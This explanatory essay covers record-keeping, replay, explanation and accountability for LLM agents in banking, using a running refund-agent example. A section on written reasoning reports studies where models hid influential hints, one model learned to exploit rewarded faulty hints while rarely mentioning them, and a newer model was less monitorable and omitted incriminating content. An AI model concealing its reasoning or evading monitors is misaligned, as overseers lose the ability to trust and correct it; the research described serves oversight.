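An agent's permissions and memory change over time, so those it has today may differ from those it had in March. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating a permissions object at the start of each task. The object lists the user's role, the permitted tools and data, and an expiry time, and nothing can expand these permissions while the task runs. The design also logs every change to the agent's memory. Fatouros and colleagues have not tested it in production, but it would suit the refund agent, which might otherwise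 save a note that a customer "is not eligible" and rely on it for months.

### Finding the out-of-date fee table

An examiner can find the error by opening the stored text of the retrieved document and comparing February's table with the one in force on 10 March. The examiner can then ask why the search tool still returned the old version.

Most simpler logs wouldn't show which fee table the agent received. The payment ledger has no entry, because the bank paid nothing. A list of tool names would show the same search whichever table came back, and adding the search terms wouldn't help if the agent typed "overdraft refund rules" in both cases. A link to the fee table could be worse than no record, because in June it would open the June version, and the agent would appear to have ignored a rule it never received.

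*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports a similar case from an experiment with invented financial data. Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same data error three times, each time calling the same four tools in the same order and escalating the problem to a human. But in the first run it worded one lookup differently and found no matching history, while in the other two it retrieved an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. The three runs would have looked identical in a log that recorded only tool names. Recording the lookup's wording was enough to expose the difference because the experiment's data never changed. A bank edits its documents, so it also needs to record what each lookup returned.

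Many logging systems leave this material out unless someone turns it on. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's standard requires the provider's name and recommends recording the temperature and the number of tokens. The messages sent to the model, the system instructions and the tool definitions are optional. A bank that accepted such defaults would know the length of the agent's input on 10 March but not its content.

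FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that US securities brokers, which FINRA oversees, might store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. Those logs would include the fee table if a firm takes "prompt" to mean the full request to the model, but not if it means only the customer's message.

Keeping the full request is technically feasible. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) released records of 241,674 model calls from agent benchmarks, each with the complete messages, tool definitions and settings. According to the paper, none of the five existing formats it compared keeps enough to resend an agent's requests word for word. Because the calls came from benchmarks, though, the researchers didn't have to protect customers' secrets.

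### Reading, replaying and changing one input

People may want three different things from such a record. Reading a past decision means finding out what the agent received and did, which requires only the record. Replaying it means running the decision again from the same context and state to see whether the output is the same, which also requires a working copy of the same version. An examiner may instead want to know what would have happened if one input had been different, for example if the agent had received March's fee table.

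Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the software supplies stored responses. A live rerun in June would retrieve June's fee table, so it would not test the March decision. Stored responses avoid this problem, but the agent may make a tool call it didn't make the first time, and the bank then needs a rule for what to return. Tools that move money also need harmless substitutes, or a replay could pay a real refund.

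Changing one input is the only one of the three that can show whether the old table caused the refusal. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a method that works as follows:

1. The software restores everything the agent had before the step in question.
2. It replaces one item, such as the result of the document search.
3. It lets the agent continue from there many times and counts the outcomes.
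4. It compares the counts with those from runs that kept the original item.

If the agent refuses 97 times out of 100 with February's table and 4 times with March's, the table almost certainly made the difference. If the agent refuses about 60 times with either table, the examiner should look for another cause, perhaps in the system instructions. The counts show how this version tends to behave, but they can't prove what it would have done for this customer on that afternoon.

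Shah also warns that rerunning an early step to test whether it caused the outcome can mislead. The software reruns all the later steps too, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because a later decision happened to come out differently. Shah's method therefore attributes the outcome to the last step at which deciding again still changes it. Shah checked this rule against artificial examples with a planted cause, which is a much easier test than a real complaint.

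### Why the same input can give different outputs

Commercial language model services often give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same output each time.

The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's probabilities depend on an enormous number of such sums.

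Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that the order of additions changes mainly with batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same numbers every time. The order changes because the server uses different calculation routines for large and small batches. The refund agent's request could therefore get slightly different probabilities at noon than at midnight. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one comes first, and with it the rest of the answer.

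The researchers measured the effect by asking a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With new routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model, although the researchers had not yet optimised them much.

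Providers also make changes that their customers can't see. New hardware or software can alter the rounding, and some changes introduce errors. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a report by Anthropic that a faulty build of Anthropic's word-selection software had produced random anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes. Shah notes that some of the newest models may not accept a temperature setting of zero.

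### How often decisions repeat

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions from company filings, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs. At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical text every time. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 2 of 16 runs (12.5%). Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit all regulated tasks and class the largest as non-compliant.

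That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Five models are too few to establish that size is the cause, and Thinking Machines got perfect repetition from a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B by changing only the calculation routines. The test also counted a one-character difference as a failure, so two refusals that gave the same reasons in different words would not have matched.

An examiner would usually care more about whether the decision repeats than whether the sequence of tool calls does. *Replayable Financial Agents* analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. In 84% of the data-error cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs, but it called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In three compliance cases, a smaller model repeated its sequence of tools but reached different decisions.

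The number of runs affects these percentages. Khatchadourian calculates that a system giving one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in all of three runs 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43% of the time. A bank that claims its agent "always gives the same answer" should therefore say how many runs it tested.

In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran newer models three times each on 100 invented cases for *DFAH-Bench*. Of the 600 runs, 570 were usable:

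| What the comparison covered | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Each figure is the average share of a case's runs that match its most common result. With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the figures in the last row are not far above it. Some of the variation is harmless, because the comparison counts any rewording of the agent's note to a human as a different input. Nobody has assessed how often the different paths would have mattered to a real bank.

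### Whether inspection needs exact replay

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that financial firms must be able to reproduce an AI system's decisions months or years later. If exact replay from the recorded inputs and version produced the refusal of 10 March word for word, the record would very probably contain everything that affected the outcome. An invented or incomplete record would probably fail this test. Exact replay would also make it easier to test another fee table, because one run with each table would be enough.

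The regulators that Khatchadourian and Franco cite seem to require less than the ability to regenerate identical text. The paper quotes the FSB as requiring "consistent and traceable decision-making" and the US derivatives regulator as requiring "proper documentation". Banks have never been able to rerun a clerk's decision either, and examiners have reviewed such decisions by reading the file.

Shah's approach suggests a practical compromise, which is to record the model's output too. The bank can then rerun the ordinary software around the model with the stored output and check that the rest of the process behaved as the log indicates. The examiner can see that the agent had received February's table without regenerating the refusal.

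A replay can also succeed when the decision was wrong or the record is incomplete. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a small model chose to investigate a 20-dollar discrepancy on all three attempts, although the rules required it to escalate anything of 10 dollars or more. In another, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs and compared the runs again. The records still agreed perfectly, even with every call deleted, because they were all incomplete in the same way. Only a comparison with a separate list, which the software had made as each tool finished, revealed the deletions.

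A complete record is therefore enough to establish what happened to this customer, provided that someone checks its completeness against an independent source. To establish whether other customers face the same problem, the bank also needs a working copy of the system. The copy doesn't have to give the same output every time. If it refuses a valid request in 30 reruns out of 100, an examiner should know about that variation.

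### Personal data in the record

The strongest objection to keeping full context is that it creates a second copy of customers' private data. The record of the refusal may show the day the customer's salary arrived. OpenTelemetry's standard warns that the field for input messages is likely to hold personal data, and an older edition, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, gave privacy as a reason to let companies switch off the capture of prompts. EU data-protection law also forbids firms to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Firms can reduce the risk in several ways, but most of them also remove evidence.

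One is redaction. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool that tests agents against recorded runs, removes sensitive values before it writes anything to storage. This prevents anyone from stealing those values from the bank's records, but also from recovering them later. If the software had masked dates and amounts, the examiner could not check whether the customer covered her overdraft in time. A replay would also give the model different text from what it had in March.

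A bank could store a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, in place of the text. As Khatchadourian notes, a hash can reveal that something changed but can't explain the change. Hashes work well for the fee table, because the bank can keep one copy of every version and find the one that matches, but they work badly for the customer's messages if she has the only remaining copy. Hashes of short values such as account balances also offer little privacy, since a computer can try every plausible amount until one matches.

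Fatouros and colleagues prefer, where possible, to store references to sensitive evidence rather than copies, so that the evidence stays in one place under its existing protections. This fails if someone later edits or deletes the original, so each reference has to point to a fixed version.

Access controls preserve the most evidence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows companies to store request content separately from the rest of the log. Engineers could then see errors and timings, while only investigators could open customers' messages. But an intruder or a dishonest investigator could still misuse the stored messages.

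Deleting data after a set retention period limits the damage from all of these weaknesses, but once the data is gone, the bank can no longer answer a complaint properly.

Much of the context isn't personal, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The fee table, the system instructions, the settings and the agent's permissions belong to the bank. It can keep one copy of each version for many years and put only a version number in each customer's record. It can restrict access to messages, balances and memory more tightly and delete them sooner. After it deletes them, an examiner could still tell that the agent had used the wrong fee table on 10 March, but not whether the customer had qualified for a refund.

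### Evidence held by an outside provider

The bank can log what it sends to the model's provider and what it gets back, but it can't see the exact model, hardware, batch size or extra filters used to produce the answer. *DFAH-Bench* lists the model behind each request as unverified, even though the providers' replies carried the same model names that Khatchadourian had requested. If the bank replayed the March refusal and got a different result, it could not tell whether the cause was an unannounced update or the ordinary effect of a busy server.

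Some services store the conversation on the provider's servers, so the bank's software sends only the newest message and an identifier. A log of the bank's requests would then lack most of what the model read. The bank would have to download the history and keep its own copy before the provider deleted it. OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider named in a log may not be the one that ran the model, because many companies, including resellers, offer access through the same interface.

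FINRA encourages brokers to check whether their supervision of outside vendors is adequate. A bank generally remains accountable for a system it buys, so it would want its contract to require fixed version names, notice of changes, continued access to old versions, a minimum period for keeping the provider's logs and a right for examiners to see them. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large AI company.

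The bank can instead run an openly available model on its own computers, which lets it store the exact model file and control the software around it. Khatchadourian ran two small models this way, eight times each on 50 simple account-matching cases. The decision, text and tool calls were identical within each of the 99 usable groups of runs. However, every case required the same four lookups, so the task was much more predictable than a conversation with a customer about a fee.

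## Whether an explanation shows how a decision was made

A full record of the refusal on 10 March would include February's fee table. It might also include the agent's own account, for example that it declined the refund because the bank's policy made no exception for late salaries. An examiner can't tell from that account alone whether the stated reason produced the refusal, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. The customer, the examiner and the bank's engineers may also want different things from an explanation.

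### Four kinds of explanation

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in German Credit, a set of old loan records that researchers often use for tests. The letter gives the applicant's risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and names the length of the loan as the strongest factor. It adds that a "critical" credit history counted slightly in the applicant's favour, since over 40% of approved borrowers had one too. It recommends a much shorter loan, ideally about 18 months.

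An explanation can mean the **mechanism**, which is how the system turns any input into an output. For a loan model, this would be the complete formula or set of decision trees. The letter doesn't describe it, and few applicants would learn much from reading a thousand decision trees.

The **factors** are the inputs that led to this particular output, such as the length of the loan. *A Nested Model for AI Design and Validation* (Dubey, Yang and Hattab, 2024) puts questions about a model's inner workings in one layer and questions about a single prediction in another. The two lists of questions are nearly the same, which suggests that people easily confuse the two kinds of question.

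A **justification** is a reason that would make the decision right. The letter's remark about credit history may accurately describe a factor in the decision, but a lender would struggle to defend counting a "critical" history in an applicant's favor. Conversely, a good reason to refuse a loan, such as repayments the applicant can't afford, may have played no part in the model's output.

An **actionable notice** tells the applicant what to change to get a different result. The advice to ask for 18 months looks actionable, but the letter doesn't say whether a shorter loan would lower the risk from 70% to below 25%. If it wouldn't, an applicant who follows the advice will be refused again.

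Arunkumar V (2026) studied this last problem in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. In one test case, a family applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact alone bars the family. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be turned away because of the home.

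The study covers 141,750 explanations by 20 language models, based on seven sets of written rules for which a program can calculate the result of any change. In six of the seven sets, when two or more separate reasons barred a request, fixing only one almost never reversed the refusal. Checking whether the stated reasons were true identified the explanations that would help no better than chance. In 92% to 99% of these refusals, the newest commercial models cited enough reasons that changing them could reverse the decision, while the weakest model did so in 23%. The test cases were spread evenly across possible applications, so real applicants may face overlapping reasons more or less often. A bank with written rules can address this problem cheaply by having ordinary software list every rule that bars the request before a language model writes the letter.

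### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model has a mechanism that a person can follow, such as a scorecard that adds up points for a handful of facts. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation of an opaque model is an approximation, so it must be wrong for some inputs. If it always matched the model, the organisation could use the explanation and throw the model away.
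2. In high-stakes decisions a wrong explanation does real damage, because it hides errors from the people who could correct or contest them.
3. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and past arrears, a well-built interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Organisations should therefore not use an opaque model for such decisions where an interpretable one performs as well.

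The first premise is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. A narrower explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Your debts raised your estimated risk" may be true even though nobody could rebuild the model from it.

The third premise matters most, and it is an empirical claim. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models fit the same data almost equally well, a simple one is probably among them. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

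Lenders often report a different experience. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), models that combine many decision trees now dominate tests of credit scoring, and they beat interpretable baselines such as logistic regression by enough that lenders won't give them up. But logistic regression is a weak test of Rudin's claim, which concerns the best interpretable model a skilled team can build. Building that model takes more effort than fitting a standard one. The gap varies between datasets, so a lender needs to measure it on its own loans. Rudin suggested requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

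Language is a harder case for her. A scorecard needs columns of data, and a customer's message such as "my wages came late and you took 35 dollars" has none. The bank could still keep the language model out of the decision. The model would read the message and identify the fee, and a fixed rule would check the account and decide whether to refund it. Only the model's reading would be opaque, and a person could check that against the message. This arrangement suits refunds that the fee table covers, but it helps much less with requests that no rule anticipates, which may be why the bank wanted an agent.

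### Feature attribution

Lenders that keep an opaque model usually add feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to those outputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

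Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from an applicant's debts and time in their job, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%:

| Debts | Long in the job | New in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 14% |
| Medium | 16% | 32% |
| High | 20% | 40% |

An applicant with high debts and a new job has a risk of 40%. To divide up her risk, the method has to compare her with someone else, such as a typical approved customer with low debts and a long time in the job, whose risk is 10%. The method then has to account for the 30-point difference.

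Changing the debts first raises the risk from 10% to 20%, so the debts add 10 points. If the job changes first, the risk is 14% before the debts change and 40% after, so the debts add 26 points. The Shapley value of an input is its effect averaged over every order in which the inputs could change, so the debts get 18 points. The new job adds 4 points if it changes first and 20 if it changes second, so it gets 12. The two values add up to the total rise of 30 points, from 10% to 40%.

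The same applicant can also be compared with a typical applicant, who has medium debts, a long time in the job and a risk of 16%. Her debts then get 6 points (the average of 4 and 8) and her new job gets 18 (the average of 16 and 20). The new job is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant are the same. She also can't tell from either set of figures what to do. Reducing her debts to medium would leave her at 32% and still refused, while staying in the job long enough would bring her down to 20%.

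Real models have more inputs, and 30 inputs give over a billion combinations to try. For many models the software therefore tries only a sample of the combinations, so two runs can give slightly different answers.

Tests of these methods have found more serious faults. In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed that tiny changes to an input could alter the explanation considerably while barely affecting the model's prediction. The same year Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of image-recognition models with random numbers. Some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts of each picture, so their highlights could hardly have shown what the models had learned. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers designed to discriminate by race and showed that LIME, and to a lesser extent SHAP, could be made to rank harmless inputs as the most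 important.

Researchers also disagree about how to score an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model did. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the cited inputs are enough on their own to produce the output, and comprehensiveness, which tests how much the output changes when those inputs are removed. In the housing refusal, "Your assets are too high" gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because the assets alone bar the family, but the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because removing them doesn't change the refusal.

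Shanklin and colleagues think there need not be a single right measure, because the phrase "reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open which comparisons matter. They think whoever picks a measure has to defend it for the purpose at hand. That seems right, but it gives a lender some freedom to pick the measure its explanations happen to pass. An examiner should therefore ask which comparison case and measure the lender chose, and whether it chose them before seeing the results.

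### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. If the refund agent wrote that the fee table allowed no refund, and refused for that reason, its reasoning was faithful even though its decision was a mistake.

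There is some reason to trust the reasoning a model writes before its answer more than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the model's later words depend partly on its earlier ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

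The most common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a faulty hint earned a reward. The model learned to use the hints, but in most settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

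Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the main test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size poorly predicted its rate.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Overall, one automated judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, while a combination of keyword searches and other judges found one in 82.6%. No human labelled a sample to show which was more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in the Anthropic experiment, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Still, in many cases in both experiments, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

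Young found that models acknowledged a hint least often, only 35.5% of the time, when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A customer who writes "you told me last week that I'd get this back" gives a customer-service agent much the same kind of hint, and the agent might pay her while citing only the fee policy. Young also found that models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% of the time in a rough keyword count) than in their final answers (about 28.6%). A bank that stores only the reply to the customer would lose most of these mentions, and some providers return only a summary of the reasoning.

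Tests with planted hints may make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead asked models whether one thing was greater than another and, separately, whether the second was greater than the first. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, can't have been guided only by its arguments. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning on 0.04%. The two kinds of test measure different failures, so the low figure doesn't disprove the high ones from tests with hints. But it suggests that outright rationalisation is rare in some models when nothing pushes them towards an answer.

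Newer models are not clearly improving in this respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect aspects of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cause harm. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concluded from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The blogger thezvi writes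 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also reported a further decline in some tests of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A bank can test a model's stated reason without having to trust it. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a simple test. A model picks one candidate and gives a fact that a rival lacked. The researchers add that fact to the rival's profile and ask the model to choose again. If the refund agent's stated reason for refusing is that the customer covered her overdraft too late, the bank can change the date in a replay, just as it could swap the fee tables, and see whether the agent still refuses.

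### What the law requires

US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. As Mondaq notes, Regulation B still applies this duty to lenders that use AI. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

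Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender has to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the interpretation, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. Regulation B also doesn't require the lender to justify its decision or tell the applicant how to get approved.

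It also leaves lenders a good deal of choice. The acceptable ways to select reasons in the interpretation include comparing the applicant with people who only just passed and with all applicants. The loan example above showed that changing the comparison can reverse the order of the reasons. If a model has a dozen factors and the notice lists only four, two lenders with the same model could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

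The EU AI Act has separate provisions for businesses that use AI and individuals affected by it. Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any features that help explain its output. Article 86 gives affected people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the output of most types of stand-alone high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

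EU data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice clarified the scope of that right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result.

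Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must still give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake. The authority may therefore see the mechanism while the customer receives only the factors. The phrase "actually applied" also seems to rule out a persuasive account that a language model made up afterwards.

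### Whether controls on outcomes can replace explanation

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in its June draft, gives firms a choice between adopting a more explainable system, where appropriate and feasible, and considering compensating controls. These include tighter limits on the system's use, comparison with a rival model, stress tests, more thorough validation and closer human oversight. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that the final version in October kept this choice.

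The draft accepts limited explainability in some fraud detection, where opaque models may perform much better, but calls for more explainability in credit decisions. If controls can't bring the risk within the firm's own tolerance, the firm should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. This is fairly close to Rudin's position, except that Rudin would start with the interpretable model, while the FSB lets each firm set the tolerance that determines when to consider switching to one.

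Controls on outcomes have a good record elsewhere. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. For the refund agent, such controls might work better than explanations. The agent's explanation for each refusal, that the table allowed no refund, would have sounded correct. A separate program that checked each day's refusals against the current fee table would have found the problem with February's table within a day.

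They work less well when the firm can't observe the outcome. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. A model could reject thousands of reliable borrowers and still have an excellent record on the loans it approved.

Good results on past data can also rest on a pattern that fails in use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern held in the hospital records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. A person reading the rules noticed the problem, which an accuracy test on those records would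 not have caught. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients because they couldn't tell what other misleading patterns it had learned. Monitoring after deployment would eventually have revealed the error, but only after patients had been harmed.

A low error rate also doesn't give individuals the reasons they are entitled to. Regulation B applies to every refusal, including correct ones. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms both to monitor outcomes and to make sure decisions can be explained, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

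Controls on outcomes are therefore probably enough for the refund agent when the fee table gives a clear answer, because the bank can check every refusal and repay any customer it wrongly turned away. They would not be enough if the bank let the same agent decide who can have an overdraft.

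## What accountability means when a machine acts

The bank in the running example owes a 45-dollar refund to Maria Lopez, who has since closed her account. The agent's account search skips closed accounts, so the agent finds and pays a different Maria Lopez. The bank has a complete record of the payment and a correct explanation of the mistake, but neither determines who has to answer for it to the customer and perhaps to an examiner.

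### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a company and its regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to mean only that an organisation seems open and well run. Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed his narrower definition for studying EU institutions.

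Much of what companies describe as accountability falls outside this definition. A bank that publishes its AI policy is transparent, but no particular body can question the bank about it. A bank that consults customers before it launches an agent lets them participate, but accountability mostly comes afterwards, when the bank has to defend what it did. Someone who can switch the agent off has control over it but may never have to explain anything.

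Some scholars leave consequences out of the definition of accountability and count any relationship in which the actor reports, justifies and debates its conduct. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible consequence is only volunteering information. The forum needn't impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone but can expose a failing for parliament to act on. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as bad publicity, which makes the definition rather broad, since almost any well-known company can suffer bad publicity.

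The bank is the actor in the case of the misdirected refund. It may face several forums with different questions, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". An examiner might want to know whether the bank tested its account search, while a court would ask whether the bank still owes Lopez 45 dollars. The agent can't take the bank's place because, although it can generate an apology and a list of reasons, it has no duty to give them and nothing to lose if the forum rejects them. Retraining the agent or switching it off would fix the problem without holding anyone to account.

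### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1968 that a sea captain can be responsible for a shipwreck in several senses. The same is true of responsibility for the bank's mistake.

**Causal responsibility** belongs to anything that helped cause the outcome. The agent's choice of account, the search tool and the engineer who built the tool all helped cause the wrong payment. Causal responsibility doesn't imply wrongdoing, since even a storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck.

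**Role responsibility** comes with a position. The head of customer service is responsible for refunds, so it's her job to put this one right, even if she was on holiday when it happened.

Someone deserves **blame** only if they did something wrong and have no good excuse. The engineer is to blame if he knew that the search skipped closed accounts and told nobody. If the bank tested the tool thoroughly but never happened to try two customers with the same name, perhaps nobody is to blame.

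**Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. The bank owes Lopez her 45 dollars whether or not anyone was at fault.

Accountability differs from all four. The bank may have to account to its examiner for a payment that turns out to be correct, or for a mistake the examiner decides was nobody's fault. An executive who announces that she takes full responsibility usually means the problem falls within her role, but customers may think she has accepted blame or promised to pay them.

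### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. One of his examples is a lift whose software learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on an upper floor. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed. Because he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he considered it wrong to use such weapons.

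Their shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines learn behaviour that nobody controls or can foresee.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore, when such behaviour does harm, nobody is responsible.

One objection is that people rarely need to foresee the exact event to be blamed for it. A dog owner who leaves the gate open can't predict whom the dog will bite, but is to blame if it bites someone. Similarly, a bank that lets an AI agent move money can predict that some payments will go to the wrong people, even if it can't predict which ones. Defenders of the argument can reply that a vague expectation of trouble isn't enough for blame. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, but people don't blame a careful driver for an unavoidable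 accident.

That reply is fair, but it weakens the case that machines have created a new problem. If the bank took every reasonable precaution and the agent still paid the wrong Lopez, perhaps nobody is to blame. The same would be true if a careful clerk had made an understandable mistake. Peter Königs (2022) argues that believers in the gap haven't made clear when it arises.

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the claim that nobody has control. He argues that military commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. At the bank, the equivalent person is the manager who decides whether to launch the agent, how much it may pay and when to stop it. A critic could answer that a commander shares responsibility with soldiers who understand their orders and can refuse them, while the manager has no such subordinate.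 She also decides to use the agent without deciding what it will do in each case, so she might be responsible for the launch but not for every later payment.

How much control people have depends on the system. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, because their makers can't test behaviour the machines haven't learned yet. The refund agent's language model normally keeps the same parameters from one chat to the next. The bank can test the agent for months, limit its payments and check the payments against account records each night. Customers will still write things no tester thought of, so some of the agent's behaviour will remain unpredictable.

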